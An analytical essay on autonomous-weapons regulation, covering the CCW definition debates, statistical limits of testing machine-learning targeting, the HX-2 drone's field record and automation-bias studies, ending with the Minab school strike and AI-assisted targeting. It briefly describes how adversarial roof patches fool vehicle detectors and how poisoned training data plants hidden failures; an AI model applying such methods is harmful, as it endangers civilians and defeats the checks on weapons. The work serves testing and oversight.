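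The phrase "capable of" widens the definition further. Read literally, the definition could include a sensor that could help select a target but never has. The camera on weapon D might count if its video could feed software that directs a munition like B. Sari points out that states party to Additional Protocol I might then have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. He says a wide definition is not necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether states intended this one.

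One advantage of a wide definition is that it stops a military from splitting an autonomous weapon into parts that each look harmless. But it suits limits on use better than it suits testing and review. A commander can limit how long a network attacks, and over what area, without knowing exactly which sensors it will use. A tester, however, needs to know what to test, and a reviewer's approval of one combination of machines does not cover the combination that will exist after the next software update.

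Negotiators also worked on an exclusion for weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. On the last day of the talks, the Chair put on record his understanding that a particular formation picked out by personnel counts as a specific group, but a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects does not. Directive 3000.09 draws nearly the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. If an army fired B only at a column its officers had already found, B would fall outside the Geneva definition as well.

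Brazil had wanted a stricter exclusion that also took account of the circumstances of the attack. Otherwise, it argued, a weapon could escape the definition merely because someone had named its target, even if the operator did not know where or when it would strike. Israel thought the essential question was who determines the target. Brazil's concern seems justified for a munition that follows one identified car across a city, since an operator can choose the car without knowing who will be standing next to it.

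The Chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The definition could therefore cover some versions of weapon C, such as a munition that can be switched between waiting for approval and attacking by itself, because it is capable of attacking by itself in either mode. Its owner could still rely on the exclusion by arguing that an operator who presses "confirm" has determined the specific target. That argument depends on whether accepting a machine's suggestion counts as determining a target.

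### The trouble with "loss of life"

Whether an attack kills anyone depends partly on who is there. Weapon A may destroy an unattended radar without hurting anybody, then kill a crew of four at the next one. If the definition depended on the result of each attack, Weapon A would count as a lethal autonomous weapon in the second attack but not in the first.

Negotiators had long struggled with the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes an earlier version that defined it as "the capacity to cause death to a person" but added that a weapon still counts if it is used only to damage objects or cause injury. In September 2026 the Chair proposed "with lethal force". Greece considered lethality crucial. Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Denmark noted that IHL's rules on weapons contain no test of lethality.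 Several delegations would have accepted simply "force".

The Chair removed most of the difficulty on the last day by explaining that "is capable of" applies to the whole description, including how the weapon engages its target. On this reading, A always counts because its warhead can kill. So does almost any weapon with a warhead, even one designed to hit only empty vehicles. A drone that catches other drones in a net and a system that only jams radios probably do not count.

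A government that wants a narrower rule could still quote "results in loss of life" and argue for a literal reading. The Chair gave his explanation orally, as the understanding the group had worked from. If negotiators want that explanation to prevail, they would do better to write "capable of causing death" into the text.

### The November conference

The report recommended that the treaty's members endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress but was enough to start negotiations. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to turn the text into a protocol, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve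 nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain and China called for a mandate that could win wide agreement, but did not say that the mandate had to lead to a treaty.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals for such a mandate that appeared in October. Seven countries from different regions proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

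Support for a binding treaty was narrower than that vote suggests. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members, just over half, that were ready to negotiate from the Geneva text. Midway through the November conference, the campaign reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that the number backing a binding instrument had reached 98, which might have been enough if the conference had decided by majority vote.

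The conference ended on 20 November with a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will itself recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*). Treaty supporters got Schialer's end date but not his commitment to a protocol. The group decides by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028, as their opposition prevented a treaty mandate this time.

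The undecided legal status will also affect the drafting, because governments will not know for two years whether they are writing guidance or a treaty. A government may accept a detailed limit on duration or retraining as guidance but resist the same words in a treaty.

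## Whether testing can show how a weapon using machine learning will fail

The Geneva text mentions machine learning at most once, as an example, and otherwise relies on general duties such as realistic testing. That may be enough if testing a weapon's conduct reveals its dangers, because a regulator can then put weapons A and B through the same trials and reject whichever one hits the wrong things, without asking what software either uses. But if B can pass every reasonable trial and then fail badly in use, the regulator needs to know about its neural network.

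The Pentagon's testers lean towards treating machine learning as a special case. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. The guidebook treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", which ordinary software tests can handle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want extra tests for weapons with machine learning, make roughly the same distinction.

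### What a run of clean trials proves

If a weapon chooses wrongly in a fraction *p* of its encounters and the trials are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, a tester can work out how large *p* would have to be for such a run to be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, whether it is a landmine or uses a neural network. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1 per cent.

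Few armies will fire 3,000 munitions to test one model. Replaying recorded video is far cheaper, but video frames are rarely independent. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 3,316 frames of military footage from only 80 videos. For a detector that made no mistakes on those frames, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.09 per cent if every frame counted as a separate trial. If the frames of each video succeed or fail together, there are only 80 trials, and the bound is about 3.7 per cent.

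The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the encounters to come. Suppose an army runs 300 clean trials of weapon B in forests, but 30 per cent of its real encounters happen in a desert:

*p* = 0.7 × *p*(forest) + 0.3 × *p*(desert)

If 10 per cent of the desert encounters go wrong, the overall failure rate is at least 3 per cent, even if B never makes a mistake among trees. That is three times the limit that the trials seemed to support. Until someone has flown B in the desert, its failure rate there could be anything up to 100 per cent. The forest rate is probably below 1 per cent, so a tester can claim only that the overall rate is below 30.7 per cent.

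Testers cannot draw a random sample of encounters from the next war. If they could, 300 would be enough. Instead, they have to test each combination of conditions separately. Four terrains, three kinds of weather, two times of day and three sorts of camouflage make 72 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 21,600 trials, and someone has to decide which of these conditions matter.

Weapon A's matching rule helps with that decision because it uses only frequency and pulse spacing. Trees and sand should therefore make little difference, although hills can reflect or block radio signals. Weapon B has no list of relevant features, so its testers have to find out by trial which parts of the picture affect the score.

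### When the scene changes

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network to tell ten military vehicles apart in a standard collection of radar images, and it scored 99.1 per cent on the usual test. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still scored 73.3 per cent, when guessing would give 10. Apparently the ground around each vehicle was distinctive enough to identify the vehicle. A tester who saw only the 99.1 per cent could not tell how much of it depended on the vehicles.

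A newer collection of pictures covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several landscapes. Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, and it identified 96.8 per cent of them in new pictures from the same places. It identified only 22.8 per cent at a factory, in a city and in woodland. When Shaya repeated the experiment with the surroundings blanked out, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. The drop in accuracy between landscapes is far steeper than in my invented forest-and-desert example above.

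Accuracy also depended on how far the radar's downward viewing angle was from those in the training data. With the number of training pictures held constant, it averaged about 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, about 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not improve accuracy.

Detectors that use other sensors show similar drops. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), an infrared detector scored 0.608 out of 1 on one dataset for how well its output overlapped the true targets, but only 0.001 on satellite images of tiny ships.

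These are laboratory results on narrow collections, and an army that trained its network on many landscapes should see smaller drops. But the bad scores could not have been predicted from the good ones. A network's confidence estimates do not always help either. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental American targeting algorithm that was correct about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. The official who described the experiment said the algorithm had been trained on the wrong data.

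Engineers distinguish several kinds of distribution shift, and more varied pictures do not cure all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets out the main ones, with *x* for the input and *y* for the correct label:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs *x* change, for example because the weapon moves from forest to desert.
- **Label shift.** The mix of labels *p*(*y*) changes, while each kind of object looks the same as before.
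- **Concept shift.** The inputs stay the same but the correct label for them, *p*(*y*|*x*), changes.

Label shift can make a weapon's matches much less reliable without changing its error rates. Suppose B recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. Against an armoured column with 95 tanks and 5 civilian lorries, fewer than one in a thousand of its matches will be civilian vehicles. On a road with one tank for every 99 civilian vehicles, slightly more than half of its matches will be civilian vehicles. The same arithmetic applies to a hand-written rule, which is a good argument for limiting where any autonomous weapon may operate.

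Concept shift also affects a weapon whatever kind of software it uses, because neither a neural network nor a rule can detect from a picture alone that a bus has stopped carrying troops.

### Patterns that hide a vehicle

An enemy can search for failures that would almost never occur by chance. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes printed patterns designed to stop a network from detecting cars from above. A computer repeatedly adjusted each pattern to lower the highest detection score in the picture, penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

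Woo and Lee tried a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, and long strips on the ground around it. The strips worked better in digital pictures, reducing the detection score by 85.5 per cent on average. But the roof patch was more effective outdoors, where it cut the score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Testers who relied on digital pictures alone would have prepared for the wrong pattern. Woo and Lee also found that simulating bad weather during the design did not necessarily make the patterns more effective.

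The experiment gave the attacker every advantage, including full access to the network's parameters, and the detector was old. The attack also hid vehicles from the detector, which mainly protects an enemy's tanks. A pattern that made a lorry look like a tank would be worse for civilians, but Woo and Lee did not try to produce one.

Even so, the experiment shows a limit of the 3/*n* formula, which estimates the failure rate only for encounters like those in the trials. An enemy who finds one reliable pattern can put it on every vehicle, and a failure that never occurred in 3,000 trials may then occur daily. An enemy can also deceive Weapon A with a decoy that sends out the right signal, but the weapon's designers can predict which decoys will work by reading the rule.

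### What retraining does to earlier results

Retraining changes weapon B's parameters, so the earlier version's 300 trials without a failure are only indirect evidence about the new version. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, every retraining changes a model's performance, and engineers generally cannot predict how much or in what way.

For example, Liezenga and colleagues, whose team included several European arms companies, tested eight families of ready-made detectors on military footage that no public model could have used in training. They then trained each detector further on civilian drone footage from China and tested it again. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms.

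| Detector | Footage from the air | Footage from the ground | All footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, before retraining | 13.3 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| YOLO11, after | 18.8 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| RT-DETR, medium version, before | 17.5 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| RT-DETR, medium version, after | 27.1 | 18.9 | 26.7 |

Both detectors improved on the pictures that resembled their new training data and got worse on the others. RT-DETR is more worrying because its overall score hardly moved, so someone who compared only the overall scores before and after the update would conclude that it had changed almost nothing.

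The experiment has two weaknesses. All the aerial footage came from one French site and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effect of the viewpoint is hard to separate from the effect of the place. The scores also look worse than they should, because detectors lost marks for drawing boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel. Neither weakness explains why the same detector did so much worse on the same ground footage after retraining.

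Shaya found a subtler version of this. A network trained on pictures of 40 vehicles from a low angle identified only 22.4 per cent of them when the radar looked down from 45 degrees higher. Shaya then added training pictures from the higher angle for 30 of the 40. The network did well on those 30, but its accuracy on the other ten fell to 9 per cent, and it labelled nearly nine in ten of their pictures as one of the 30. An army that updates its weapon with last week's pictures could get the same effect. The weapon would recognise last week's tanks better, but might be more likely to mistake an unfamiliar tractor for one of them.

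Some of the earlier evidence is recoverable if testers have both versions of the software. They can run the old and new networks on a large set of recorded pictures and count how often the two disagree. In the conditions those pictures represent,

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

because the new network can only be wrong where the old one was wrong or where they differ. If the old rate was below 1 per cent and the networks disagree on 0.5 per cent of the pictures, the new rate is below about 1.5 per cent. Nobody has to fire a munition to learn this. But the method cannot vouch for the desert if the pictures all come from forests, and it gives little comfort when the networks disagree often.

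The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires programme managers to specify what will trigger new tests after a weapon is in the field, and requires testers to support ways of going back to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble. Testers also keep an independent set of test data that includes unfamiliar conditions. Withholding this data from developers keeps them from fitting the network to its tests over repeated updates.

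If a weapon keeps learning after deployment, there is no pause in which to test each change. The 3/*n* formula assumes a constant failure rate over *n* trials, and a munition that changes its parameters *θ* in flight has no such rate. Militaries do not appear to have published trials of such a munition. The Department of Defense's manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because test procedures for it are immature.

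### One drone on the range and at the front

Militaries publish few test results, but press reports and leaks allow a rough comparison for one weapon, the HX-2, a loitering munition from the German company Helsing. According to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), its software can pick out a target, and the drone flies on by itself once the pilot confirms the target. In that mode it is close to weapon C.

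UNITED24 Media relayed reports of a secret German trial in which the HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches. At an exercise in Lithuania, it scored 15 hits and two near-misses, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026). In Ukraine, it hit its target in five of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt. The last column below applies the same 95 per cent standard as before.

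| Where | Hits | Miss rate observed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| German trial | 17 of 17 | 0% | 16% |
| Exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 | 12% | 33% |
| Ukrainian front | 5 of 14 | 64% | 85% |

Seventeen launches without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of one in seven. A small sample can also make a weapon look worse than it is. The Jerusalem Post reported that a rival German drone, the Virtus, missed both its strikes at an exercise in Kenya, but a drone that normally hits three times in four would miss both in about one such exercise in sixteen.

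Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the German and Ukrainian results. If the HX-2 had been equally reliable in both places, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons. Something must have differed, though not necessarily the neural network. Militarnyi lists unstable video links, limited target acquisition and awkward touch controls as problems. Some of the drones lacked their AI guidance and target-acquisition components, according to a German military presentation cited in The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*.

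Helsing (2026) disputes this picture, calling the front-line tests successful and saying that the unit involved had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* quotes the company's claim of hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in three countries. Both sets of figures could be accurate. DW's reporter watched a crew abandon one mission when clouds came over, and the same crew hit a lorry on its next deployment, in better weather. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

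The HX-2 is decent evidence that results from a range may not carry over to a war, but weak evidence against machine learning, because a bad video link would impair weapon D just as much. The figures also count hits on intended targets, so they don't show how often the drone would attack a bus. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

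Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that two German attack drones passed live-fire trials in November 2026. A legal reviewer would find the number of trials and a description of the conditions much more useful than the word "passed".

### Reasons to doubt that the method is the problem

Hand-written software also surprises its makers. The American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for example, did not use neural networks. Even if engineers can read every rule, they may not foresee how thousands of rules will interact.

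Target-recognition software relied on background even before modern neural networks. Shaya cites studies from 2004 and 2005 in which several methods scored well by using the ground around the same military vehicles. The flaw was partly in the data and affected more than one kind of software.

A trained model can also be the safer choice, as weapon B may be when the alternative is a munition that homes on engine heat. It is hard to say how often this is true, because public trials rarely compare weapons that use trained models with weapons that use hand-written software for the same job. A network that performs poorly alone can still help people who remain involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an American test in which AI alone identified objects with 44 per cent precision and human analysts managed about 85 per cent. When the AI showed the analysts where to look, they exceeded 95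 per cent and finished in about an hour instead of more than five.

"Machine learning" is also a broad label. The Department of Defense's manual uses the wider term "AI model" for everything from decision trees to deep networks, and deep networks themselves differ greatly. In the study by Liezenga and colleagues, YOLO11's overall score fell by almost a third after retraining, while RT-DETR's fell by less than 2 per cent. Shaya compared two networks that both scored 99.1 per cent on the standard military test. With the vehicles blanked out, one scored 73.3 per cent. The other, which its makers had pre-trained on radar images, scored 79.2 per cent, although many engineers would have expected it to pay more attention to the vehicle.

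Researchers discovered nearly all these failures by testing behaviour, which is the most awkward fact for supporters of technical rules. Shaya moved the weapon to a new landscape, counted the errors and saw accuracy fall to 22.8 per cent, without needing a theory of neural networks. A behavioural rule could require the same test.

I think this objection is right about what tests can detect, but it leaves out how testers decide which tests to run. Few people would think of testing a radar-hunting munition with the radar removed. Shaya blanked out the vehicles because networks are known to learn whatever separates the categories in their training data, whether or not it is the object that matters.

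### Explanations and proofs

Testers could run fewer trials if they could see why a network made each choice, or prove that it would never make certain choices. Both are possible to some extent.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes several ways to look for the parts of an input that matter most. One is a saliency map, which estimates how steeply the score changes with each pixel:

∂*f*(*x*, *θ*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

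Bright spots on the map mark pixels with a strong influence. If they fall on the road and the tank stays dark, the engineers have found a problem that the score alone would not have shown. According to the guidebook, this sort of evidence is important because a weapon can get a small set of tests right by luck, and decision-makers need some assurance that it is right for good reasons. The guidebook also suggests keeping diagnostic tools in fielded systems, even though they add weight and use more power.

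But a saliency map describes one image, and someone still has to choose which images to examine. According to the guidebook, current theory has also not yet produced practical tools for determining where a model will be reliable. Shaya's method of blanking out part of the image is cruder but probably more useful for this purpose, since it yields a number for a whole collection of images.

Formal verification aims at proof. For a picture *x* that the weapon correctly ignores, a typical goal is to show that

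*f*(*x*′, *θ*) < *t* for every *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most *ε* in each pixel

Here *t* is the threshold for a match. A successful proof covers more pictures than anyone could test. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, whereas vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Neurons and parameters are different units, but the difference in scale is still large. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the chips in weapons round their numbers.

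Later tools can handle bigger networks, and there is no reason to expect progress to stop. But the proof's narrow scope matters more than network size. It covers only pictures nearly identical to *x*, and a picture of the same bus in a desert, or from 30 degrees higher, has very different pixels. A proof about all buses would still need the written specification that engineers lack.

A more modest aid is an alarm that goes off when the scene looks unlike the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates such detectors for drones on whether they detect a shift and how long they take. At its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, the HX-2 munition would travel about 300 metres before an alarm that took five seconds went off. Shaya suggests a simpler check for radar, whose viewing angle is always known. If that angle is far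 from any in the training data for a candidate vehicle, the decision goes to an analyst. This check requires a record of the training data but no improvement to the network.

### What the method tells a tester

Someone who knows only how a weapon behaves can measure how often it fails in the conditions they test. Knowing the method and having access to the model and its training data help in three ways that more trials of the same kind cannot.

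Knowing what is in the training data helps testers choose which conditions to try. If a weapon's training pictures contain no deserts, or if every tank in them stands on mud, a tester can start with tanks on sand and tractors on mud. Records of where the data came from also help against poisoning, in which an enemy slips doctored pictures into the training set so that the weapon malfunctions when a rare pattern appears. Ordinary trials would almost certainly not include that pattern.

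A and B also differ in how long a test result stays valid. A's clean record still holds after a software update that does not change the matching rule, and engineers can check that the rule is unchanged by comparing two short files. For B, they would have to compare two lists of several million numbers, which will not show them which vehicles the new version will attack.

A tester who has the network's trained parameters can search for the worst case, much as Woo and Lee did, instead of waiting for it to turn up. The Department of Defense's manual therefore tells testers to seek contracts that give them access to the training data, architecture and trained parameters. It also requires tests against evasion and poisoned data.

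| Weapon | Do forest trials carry over to a desert? | After a software update | What testers need besides the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: radar-hunting munition, hand-written rules | Mostly, because the rule uses only radio signals | Compare the old and new rules, then test what changed | The matching rule |
| B: vehicle-hunting munition, frozen network | Not without trials there | Compare the two networks' outputs and run new trials | The network, its training data and a withheld test set |
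| C: same network, operator confirms | Not for the network, and operators may do better or worse there too | As for B, with operators taking part | As for B, plus realistic crews |
| D: remotely piloted drone | Partly, depending on what the pilot can see | Ordinary software tests | Realistic crews |

This favours telling testers what is inside a weapon and making them repeat their work when it changes. It is not a case for banning neural networks, since the same knowledge might show that a particular network is very good. A treaty could phrase the requirement without naming a technology, for instance by requiring testers to have whatever determines the target profile, including any data that engineers fitted it to. For A, that would mean handing over a page or two of rules, but for B it could mean several million pictures, some of them secret, which testers would need skilled staff to use.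 *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's weapons testers already lack some of the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. Most armies have far fewer testers than the Pentagon.

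## Whether human control works in practice

Most behavioural rules rely on a person who can notice a machine's mistake and refuse to go along with it. Weapon C has such a person and weapon B does not, although both use the same network. How much safer this makes C depends on how often its operator refuses a bad suggestion. If a fraction *e* of the network's suggestions are wrong, and the operator refuses a wrong one with probability *c*, then *N* suggestions lead to

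*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

wrong attacks. Suppose 4 per cent of the suggestions are wrong and the operator refuses half of those. A hundred suggestions then produce two wrong attacks. An operator who approves everything makes C as dangerous as B. Volume matters too. If faster software gives the same crew a thousand suggestions instead of a hundred, the crew has to refuse 95 per cent of the wrong ones to keep the number of wrong attacks at two.

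Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is "algorithm aversion".

### Experiments with bad advice

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 135 people to play a drone operator and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale pictures, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

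In the first experiment, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3 per cent of the time and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random. People changed their minds almost as often for a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box as for a talking humanoid.

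These people were less foolish than they may appear. They could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier trials. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and an adviser is independently right with probability *q*. When the two disagree, the person should switch if *q* > *h*. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so switching made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe without evidence that the robot was better, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. Weapon C's operator is in a similar position if the screen shows a box around a vehicle but not how often the network is wrong in this kind of terrain.

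Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel. Another group has since come closer to that, using an experiment from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn first ran it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst.

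People with some knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to change their answers on an AI's advice than people with the least or the most. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the switching rate was 20 per cent for the group with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for the middle group, and 16 per cent for the group with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them more careful. But the rate includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so it only roughly measures automation bias.

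Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture, their model predicts that cadets would adopt wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

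| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, in the laboratory | 135 people | No | 58.3% of disagreements |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 people | No | 67.3% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | 702 people | Yes | 18.2% of trials with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 236 people | Yes | 8.3% of trials with wrong AI advice |

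The last column mixes two measures, so the gap between the studies is approximate. It is still large, most plausibly because people resist bad advice much better when they can check it themselves.

The difference between cadets and civilians is harder to explain. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent. The civilians' score is barely better than guessing, so some of them may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot fully adjust for effort. The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit military education, but acknowledge that they did not test the cause. The cadets also took the survey for course credit, without the fatigue, fear or orders to hurry that they might face in combat.

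Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about as often as civilians did. This figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. They counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if they included cases where the advice confirmed an already correct answer. People who kept their answer in those cases would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

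People's statements about machines may also be a poor guide to how they act on a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants often said they distrusted a robot's moral judgement, and none described following it blindly, but few of Holbrook's participants would have said they followed a robot blindly either.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

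Automation bias can occur without modern AI. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The crews supervising the batteries could have intervened, but their organisation had taught them to leave the system on its automatic settings. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to this practice and partly to failures in the automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

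Unlike a technical rule triggered by machine learning, a rule requiring human supervision would have covered the Patriot missile system. The army could truthfully have reported that it complied with the supervision rule.

People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The formula at the start of this section leaves out such cases because it assumes a person can only remove errors. Showing that an operator makes a weapon safer also has to involve counting the errors the operator adds.

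### Recommended targets in Gaza

Software that only recommends targets falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, though the machine-learning trigger that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose can cover it. Two recent wars show how much can depend on such software.

Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues say the systems generated target recommendations and searched large databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed the results. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike Lavender had suggested. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think this was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

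If they are right, the most important human decision was setting the score threshold *t*, long before any single strike. A low threshold puts more civilians on the list. The officer who reviews the list sees each of them as a recommendation that already meets the official standard, and may need unusual confidence to reject it. Giving that officer ten minutes instead of twenty seconds might change little. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation's standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a biased operator.

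### The school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran is better documented, although the most important document is still secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was American, used two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175.

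American officials have also openly said they used the Maven Smart System to choose targets. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages in one display, and can suggest which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation of the school strike by late November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

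Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some intelligence analysts noticed the changes but nobody updated the main targeting database. Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven recommended the site as a target, that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. CNN's sources said that the targeting software had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for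 "expediency", according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much of this to blame on AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and argued that software comparing old and new satellite pictures might have caught the mistake. Officials told the New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Bloomberg's September report gives Maven a larger role, but does not say that Maven ordered the attack. Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder relays reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) wrote that it does not directly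 create targets.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct a record, software passed it on, and other people approved the result. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this is not very reassuring, because having a human make the decision did not save the school.

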